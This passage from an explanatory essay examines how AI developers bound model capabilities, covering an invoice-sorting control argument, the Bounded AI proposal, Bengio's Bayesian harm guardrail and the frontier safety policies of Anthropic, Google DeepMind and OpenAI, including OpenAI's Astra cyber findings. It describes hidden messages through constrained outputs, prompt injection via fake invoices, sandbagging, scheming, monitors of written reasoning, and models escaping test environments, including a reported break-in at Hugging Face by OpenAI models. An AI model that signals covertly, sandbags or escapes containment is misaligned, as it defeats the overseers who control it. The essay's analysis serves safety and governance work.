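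None of this is available for a general-purpose model with no stated use. For such models, Habli and colleagues adapt the scheme by Clymer and colleagues. In their version, the developer argues for each capability either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The developer therefore faces the problem of listing the capabilities again. If a company builds a specific product on a general-purpose model, the BIG structure links the company's argument about the product to the developer's argument about the model, so the company can rely on what the developer has shown and add what it knows about the use.

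Habli and colleagues also argue that a capability such as helping a novice make a biological weapon depends partly on society, because the harm requires a person with bad intentions and the necessary materials. But they accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. An operating domain gives little protection against these capabilities unless it restricts what the model can physically do.

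### A general model that only sorts invoices

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a day and uses a leading general-purpose model to assign each one to one of 12 accounts. A short program sends the model the text of an invoice and compares the answer with the list of accounts. If the answer is on the list, the program files the invoice there. Otherwise it passes the invoice to a clerk. The company can then claim:

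for every answer the model could give, the program does one of 13 things: it files the invoice under one of the 12 accounts, or it sends the invoice to a clerk

This does not show how the model would score on any dangerous task. The model may be excellent at attacking power grids, but none of the invoice system's 13 actions attacks one. A programmer wrote the list of actions, so it is complete. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is a control argument about the model because it depends on restrictions. Applied to the whole invoice system, it resembles an inability argument that works even if the model is capable.

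The company still has to consider what the 13 actions could do in combination. If filing an invoice under a certain account triggers a payment, a fraudster could put instructions to the model in the text of a fake invoice, so large payments would need a person's approval. The choice of account could also carry a hidden message to somebody outside the company who could see the accounts and knew the code. With 13 options, each invoice could carry at most log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits, which comes to about 460 bytes a day, enough for a short paragraph.

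The argument depends on several access controls:

- Only the invoice program holds the credentials for the model. Anyone else who got them would have a general-purpose model.
- Ordinary software outside the model checks the answers. An instruction to reply only with an account name is not enough, because the model might not follow it.
- The model has no tools, internet connection or memory, and the program can change only one field in the accounts.
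- The program deletes rejected answers before the clerk sees the invoice, so the model cannot send the clerk a persuasive message.
- Only a named person can add accounts or features, and each addition reopens the argument.

The unannounced updates that Lee and colleagues warn of would not change the list of possible actions, though the company would have to check again that the model sorts invoices accurately. The list therefore has an advantage over a bound based on test scores, which a new version of the model can invalidate.

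The argument is of little use to the model's developer, which sells the same model to thousands of other customers. It also weakens quickly as the system becomes more useful. If the company lets the model write emails to suppliers, nobody can examine every possible email, and the model could again trick someone into revealing a password.

### The Bounded AI proposal

Sorting invoices is a modest use of a powerful model. Supporters of a 2025 proposal called Bounded AI hope to set limits on much more valuable systems. They picture a space with one dimension for each capability and two boundaries running through it. Systems above the lower boundary deliver a large part of the benefits that people expect from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Systems above the upper boundary could cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop. If x is a system's capability profile, B(x) its benefit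 and R(x) its danger, the conjecture is that developers can build a system for which

B(x) ≥ b and R(x) < r

where b is the benefit required and r the level of danger at the upper boundary. Such a system would be strong in some capabilities and weak in others, and would therefore be useful only in certain fields. Where the developer is unsure how close a system is to the upper boundary, people must also be able to notice harmful effects and interrupt it in time.

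AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best example in the proposal's favour. It is valuable to biologists and could not cause a global catastrophe on its own. It is much less clear whether a system as broadly useful as a language model could be limited in the same way. Supporters pointed to uneven abilities in the models of early 2025, one of which answered advanced science questions but played noughts and crosses badly. That evidence is now dated, and an accidental weakness is a poor bound because the next version may not have it. In contrast, Ruan and colleagues found that the abilities of the language models they compared mostly rose together, though a system trained only on proteins might not follow that pattern.

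In some fields, the useful capability is also the dangerous one. A power grid operator would benefit from a model that finds flaws in the grid's control software, but so would an attacker. No capability profile could then make the model useful without also making it dangerous, and the operator would have to rely on controlling who uses it. The proposal's supporters recognise such high-risk fields, including medical research, and rule out fields with large, poorly understood risks.

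Developers would also need to know where the upper boundary lies, which requires the same lists and estimates as an inability argument. And a company that stays below that boundary cannot prevent a competitor from building something stronger. Supporters hope that a profitable, safer alternative would make companies less eager to race. This is a guess about how companies would behave, and it could be wrong even if the conjecture about capabilities is right.

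### A bound on the risk of each action

Another approach lets the system be capable but checks each action before the system takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a bound on the probability that an action causes harm. They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world that fits the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which, so a majority vote could be wrong. However, the true probability of harm cannot be higher than the highest probability that any member gives, so the committee can use that as its bound.

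Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight them. Let D be the data so far, x the situation and the proposed action, and P(τ | D) the plausibility of theory τ given the data. The guardrail picks the theory that maximises

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

and blocks the action if that theory's probability of harm is above a set limit. In a made-up example with three theories, a small change in the weights makes a large difference:

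| | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C | Theory picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 1% | 5% | 40% | |
| Weights, first case | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | C |
| Weights, second case | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.01 | B |

In the first case, the guardrail uses a risk estimate of 40 per cent and blocks the action, even if A is true and the action is nearly harmless. In the second, it uses an estimate of 5 per cent, which is far too low if C is true.

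Bengio and colleagues prove that this error eventually stops if the observations are independent and come from one fixed source. As data accumulate, the true theory comes to outweigh every other. Any theory the guardrail then picks has no more weight than the true one. Since its product of weight and probability of harm is at least as large, its probability of harm must be at least as high. The proof does not give the amount of data needed.

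Observations are not independent when an agent changes its surroundings, so the paper gives another result for that case. As the critique *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* summarises it, the true probability of harm stays below the highest estimate from a finite set of plausible theories. This holds at every moment, with a probability chosen in advance.

Both results hold only if the true theory is among those considered and has a starting weight above zero. If theory C were missing from the table, the guardrail's risk estimate would never exceed 5 per cent, however much data it received. The red team's list of strategies has the same weakness. According to the critique, checking this condition means checking that the system understands the world well enough to foresee harm, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve.

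According to the critique, the bound also has no fallback if the condition fails. Bengio and colleagues do note that, for independent data, if the true theory is missing, belief settles on the theories closest to it. This supports the learning process but not the bound on harm, because closeness is measured over the observations as a whole. A theory could predict everyday events very well and still badly underestimate the probability of a rare disaster.

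Even if the condition held, somebody would have to define harm and supply data about it. Bengio and colleagues leave that to future work. Their result is most promising where people already have good theories of what can go wrong, as with a chemical plant, and much less reassuring for an agent that writes and runs its own software on the internet.

### Safety over a system's whole life

Filters, access controls and guardrails apply at different times. Feakins and colleagues argue that a safety case should connect all the decisions about such measures, from the first plans for a system until its retirement. They object to separate safety cases for stages such as pre-training because a decision at one stage affects the risks at the next.

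Following the standard order in safety engineering, the developer first tries to eliminate a hazard. If that is impossible, the developer makes harm less likely or less severe and records the remaining risk. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which allows the owner to stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

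Their worked example concerns a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trace this ability to the training data, which they say is too large for the developer to design it out completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner accepts the remaining risk, including the chance that the human feedback has made the model more inclined to flatter its users.

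Both measures in this example change what the model tends to do but have little effect on what it can do. The example therefore supports a case based on safeguards, but not an inability argument. The results in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a developer could do more to limit capabilities at the first step, at least for specialised knowledge and in small models.

The harder problem is that through-life engineering usually starts from a specification, from which engineers derive the safety requirements. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such specification and so cannot list all the hazards at the start. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that designing frontier models for safety may be one of the hardest goals to achieve, and suggest that developers and users might instead apply the principle to how people use the models. (Habli is an author of all three of the York papers discussed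 here, so their agreement reflects one school of thought.)

Early decisions are still useful evidence. A developer who has filtered a subject out of the training data has a reason to expect the model to be ignorant of it, which is more than a failed test provides. But O'Brien and colleagues could measure the effect of their filter only by testing the filtered models against matching models trained without it. Few companies would pay for a second full training run of their largest model just to make that comparison.

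For the power-grid claim, the developer could leave equipment manuals out of the training data, restrict access to the model, monitor its use and name the person who accepted the remaining risk. Each of these measures would strengthen a safety case, but none would show that the model is poor at finding flaws in software, because that skill comes from the same training that makes it a good programmer.

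## Capability bounds in companies' release decisions

Companies have to decide whether to release a new model, although nobody can describe everything it can do. Most large developers reduce the problem to a few yes-or-no questions, each about whether the model has reached a particular capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies of this kind.

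Google DeepMind, for example, defines seven levels of dangerous capability. Assessors decide whether a model has reached each level, and the most important result for a release is that it has reached none of them. These yes-or-no answers don't show how close the model is to a level, since a model just below it gets the same "no" as one far below it.

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the levels, because it "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. This is an inability argument, and it depends on the list of levels being complete. The company sets the main levels by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. An unforeseen path has no level, so a model could be capable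 of causing severe harm by that path without reaching any of the levels.

OpenAI selects its thresholds differently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A threshold that nobody can test is of little use, but requiring measurability can exclude even a serious danger if the tests for it are poor. OpenAI puts less well understood risks into separate "research categories".

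### What the companies list and who decides

In late 2026, the companies had these policies in force: version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July; version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April; and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

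| Company | Capabilities listed | Who decides | When the company cannot rule a threshold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; sabotage by a model that an organisation relies on; automated research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | For sabotage, a plausible risk is enough to reach the threshold; the policy has no general rule |
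| Google DeepMind | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; stealth and awareness of its situation; AI research | An "appropriate governance function" | For stealth, the doubt itself means that the model has reached the level; elsewhere, an alert leads to closer assessment |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | The company, sometimes with its Safety Advisory Group, under a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | In 2026 it applied stronger cyber safeguards while the question was open |

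The companies' lists differ. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation, and Anthropic has none for cyberattacks. A model that could break into well-protected computer systems would therefore cross a threshold at OpenAI, but this ability alone would not cross one at Anthropic. Anthropic says its policy leaves out some risks that it considers important and deals with elsewhere. Even so, all three companies are trying to identify the capabilities that could lead to severe harm, and the differences between their lists show how much the list assumption depends on judgement.

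Most of the people who judge a company's claims about its model work for that company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk assessment. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some oversight powers. The board and the trust have to approve a decision only if the company justifies it largely by comparison with the risks from other companies' models. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out significant information, though the trust can ask for a review at any time. A finding that a model is below that threshold therefore does not require outside review, although it is the claim an outsider would most want to check.

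Google DeepMind's framework has a similar gap. It requires a safety case only once a model reaches a critical level, when the inability argument has already failed. For a model below every level, the company's own assessment is enough, although it has submitted one inability case, on scheming, to outside reviewers. If a model sets off an early alert but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. That is sensible if the alert was set too low, but the same people decide both how far the model is from the critical level and whether to move the threshold. A review of the update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several of its changes but calls its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

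### OpenAI's cyber findings

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models might reach the High level for cybersecurity, the second-highest in its framework. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the warning reflected a rise in scores on a Capture-The-Flag test, from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

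The same question came up one level higher in the summer. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- A: without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems;
- B: given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets from beginning to end.

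Either A or B is enough to make a model Critical, so OpenAI has to rule out both to show that a model is not Critical. B covers strategies that nobody has thought of yet.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It based this judgement on a few days of internal tests and on expert opinion, and published no scores with the announcement. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

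On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Astra was one of the reasons for the pause. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI estimated that running models with monitoring took about 20 per cent more computing power than running them without it.

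By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to say that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this meant that the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If the company had waited for this evidence before acting, it would have spent the 25 days after its first announcement developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

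OpenAI still released Astra two days after the finding, with stronger protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. By then, "Critical" meant that OpenAI had to rely on different evidence, about its safeguards, before it could release the model.

Both conditions for Critical also concern what the model does with little or no human help. A skilled attacker might get most of the same benefit from a weaker model by correcting its mistakes for an hour a day. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises this problem with the High level, which refers to automating attacks, because a model might greatly help human attackers before it can automate their work.

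### When doubt is enough to require safeguards

The difference between the August and September findings can be put in symbols. Suppose that tests and expert judgement place a model's capability somewhere between L and U, and that danger begins at c. A company could follow either of two rules:

apply safeguards if L ≥ c (somebody has to show danger)

apply safeguards if U ≥ c (somebody has to show safety)

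The rules lead to different decisions only when the danger threshold c is above the lower bound L but not above the upper bound U. Suppose a model can carry out somewhere between 35 and 60 per cent of a set of attacks, and 50 per cent would be dangerous. The company adds safeguards under the rule that requires proof of safety, but not under the rule that requires proof of danger.

Under the first rule, a company benefits from poor elicitation, because a low L spares it the cost of safeguards. The second rule gives the company a reason to test thoroughly, as with the forecast ranges described earlier, but only if the company, or someone checking its work, is honest about U.

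How much doubt should trigger safeguards depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, H the expected harm in that case if there are no safeguards, s the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and K their cost. Safeguards are worth having if

p × s × H > K, or p > K / (s × H)

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it, they are worth having whenever the chance that the inability argument is wrong is above 2 per cent. A company that was 97 per cent sure of its argument should therefore still add them.

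The formula does not account for who is affected. Restricting a model hurts the company and its honest customers, while the harm from releasing it would fall mostly on other people, so a company that considers only its own interests will tolerate a higher p. Restrictions can also reduce safety. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting Astra's hacking abilities would prevent some businesses and public agencies from fixing weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

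The AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion without algebra in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which introduces the template by Goemans and colleagues. AISI considers such arguments good enough for models with low capabilities, but says confidence in them should fall as results approach a threshold. Near the threshold, it matters more whether the tests resemble the real danger, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging. A test error of ten percentage points hardly matters when a model scores 5 per cent and the threshold is 50, but it could reverse the finding for a model that scores 45.

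For models near the threshold, AISI expects developers to argue from safeguards, but it points out that these arguments usually also claim that the model is unable to do certain things. A filter that stops criminals from using Astra does not prevent attacks that Astra might start by itself. OpenAI no longer needs to show that Astra is bad at hacking, but because it relies partly on monitors that read the model's written reasoning, it has to claim that Astra cannot plan an attack without the monitors noticing.

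OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape their restricted environments, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If the models fail, it is unclear how much that proves, and a later model may succeed. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI concluded afterward that it should not rely on isolated test environments alone, so evaluators can no longer assume that testing a highly capable model is itself safe.

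### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and use it.

The novel-weapons threshold concerns a stronger group, such as one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of top universities. A model crosses the threshold if such a group could use it to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, a task for which the group would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

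In its June 2026 findings on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the known-weapons threshold as reached and the novel-weapons threshold as not reached. A company needs only serious doubt that a model is below a threshold to treat that threshold as reached, and if the doubt is mistaken, the result is unnecessary protections. It needs an inability argument to treat a threshold as not reached.

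That argument is unusually hard to test for novel weapons. Evaluators can't responsibly ask a team to design a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The trial with novices described earlier provides little evidence about what a group with PhDs could do, and there are too few leading specialists for a large comparison. In its definition, Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, so evaluators also have to estimate what the group could have done with those. They can test parts of the work, such as planning an experiment or finding mistakes in a protocol, but experts have to judge what the results imply for the whole project.

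Because the threshold requires a model to replace a specialist "from start to finish", a model can increase the danger a good deal without crossing it. Suppose a project has five stages that normally need a leading specialist, and a model can replace the specialist in four of them. The model is still below the threshold, because the group has to recruit someone for the fifth. But a specialist who would never have joined the whole project might agree to answer questions about a single stage.

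Anthropic reworded this threshold on 26 May 2026, shortly before the June findings, to "better track the threat model of concern". Companies should correct a badly worded threshold, but when they do so just before applying it, they could make the finding more convincing by reporting whether the model was also below the old one.

Anthropic might not find it very burdensome to treat the novel-weapons threshold as reached too. In that case, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise governments on detecting them. By the formula above, a light burden justifies acting on a small probability. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry demand much more than the minimum in its own plan. They call for safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get around, and probably for much stronger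 protection of the model's weights.

### A threshold that tests cannot settle

Anthropic has also changed how it decides whether a model is below a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of its policy, in 2023, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to make an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, which put the burden of proof on the company. At the same time, it disclosed that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason before answering, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

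The affirmative case became hard to make for AI research capabilities. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating research. But it added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. So the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which no longer lists fixed safeguards for future capability levels.

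In the current policy, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they otherwise would, plausibly because of automated research, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. If an ordinary year brings the equivalent of a 9-fold increase in computing power, a year at double speed brings two years of progress, or an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

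Testing a model can't show whether it has crossed Anthropic's threshold for speeding up research, because that depends on how fast the field would have moved without the model. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It added that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

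A new model that nobody has used cannot reach one of Google DeepMind's levels, whatever its abilities, because the level requires that the model "has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially beyond historical rates. The company therefore needs its early alerts to detect the danger in time. To judge how close a model is to this level, the company may look at how much AI is speeding up its own research, since it does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into automating such research. This relies on the argument that the evaluators are stronger than the attackers, which is more convincing here than for hacking because few groups have more skill or computing power for AI research than Google.

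### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases before frontier training, and by November it said it had introduced them as part of its process. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release to customers. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

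A safety case written before training has to cover a model that cannot be tested because it does not exist yet. Any upper bound on its capabilities has to come from forecasts based on earlier models, with the uncertainty about doubling times and safety buffers described earlier. The developer will therefore probably have to rely more on containment. OpenAI believes that frontier training should for now take place without live internet access. If the isolation holds, this limits what a model can do during training even if the forecast of its capabilities is wrong.

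Some AI safety researchers doubt that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases once AI systems outperform the best human experts. These cases are detailed arguments that could convince an auditor that the risk of catastrophe is very low. They would require security against the most capable state hackers and strong evidence that the model is not scheming. To lower the probability of scheming from 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) to 1 per cent (odds of 1 to 99), an auditor needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence than that if a scheming model would behave well too.

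These researchers also expect that a company that could not make the case would carry on anyway, because it would lose its place among the leaders during a long pause. Anthropic's policy gives some support to this view. The company says it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the industry regardless of what others do. It promises to delay highly capable models only in certain cases, such as when it has a significant lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards, though it may pause in other cases too. The pauses at OpenAI in 2026 show that a company will sometimes accept a delay, but they lasted only weeks or months.

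In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed reducing this pressure through shared thresholds across the industry, with developers demonstrating adequate safeguards before they pass each one. The company wants the requirements for passing the first threshold to focus on how reliably people can monitor a model. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier.

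OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by *perplexity*, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values indicating better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Developers can track perplexity throughout training, and unlike a benchmark, it does not stop being informative once models solve the hardest tasks. But it does not directly measure any particular danger. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one was trained on far more text about viruses.

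Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are also hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It misses improvements from scaffolds too. GPT-6 Astra scored very differently in the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, even though its weights, and therefore its perplexity, were the same in both.
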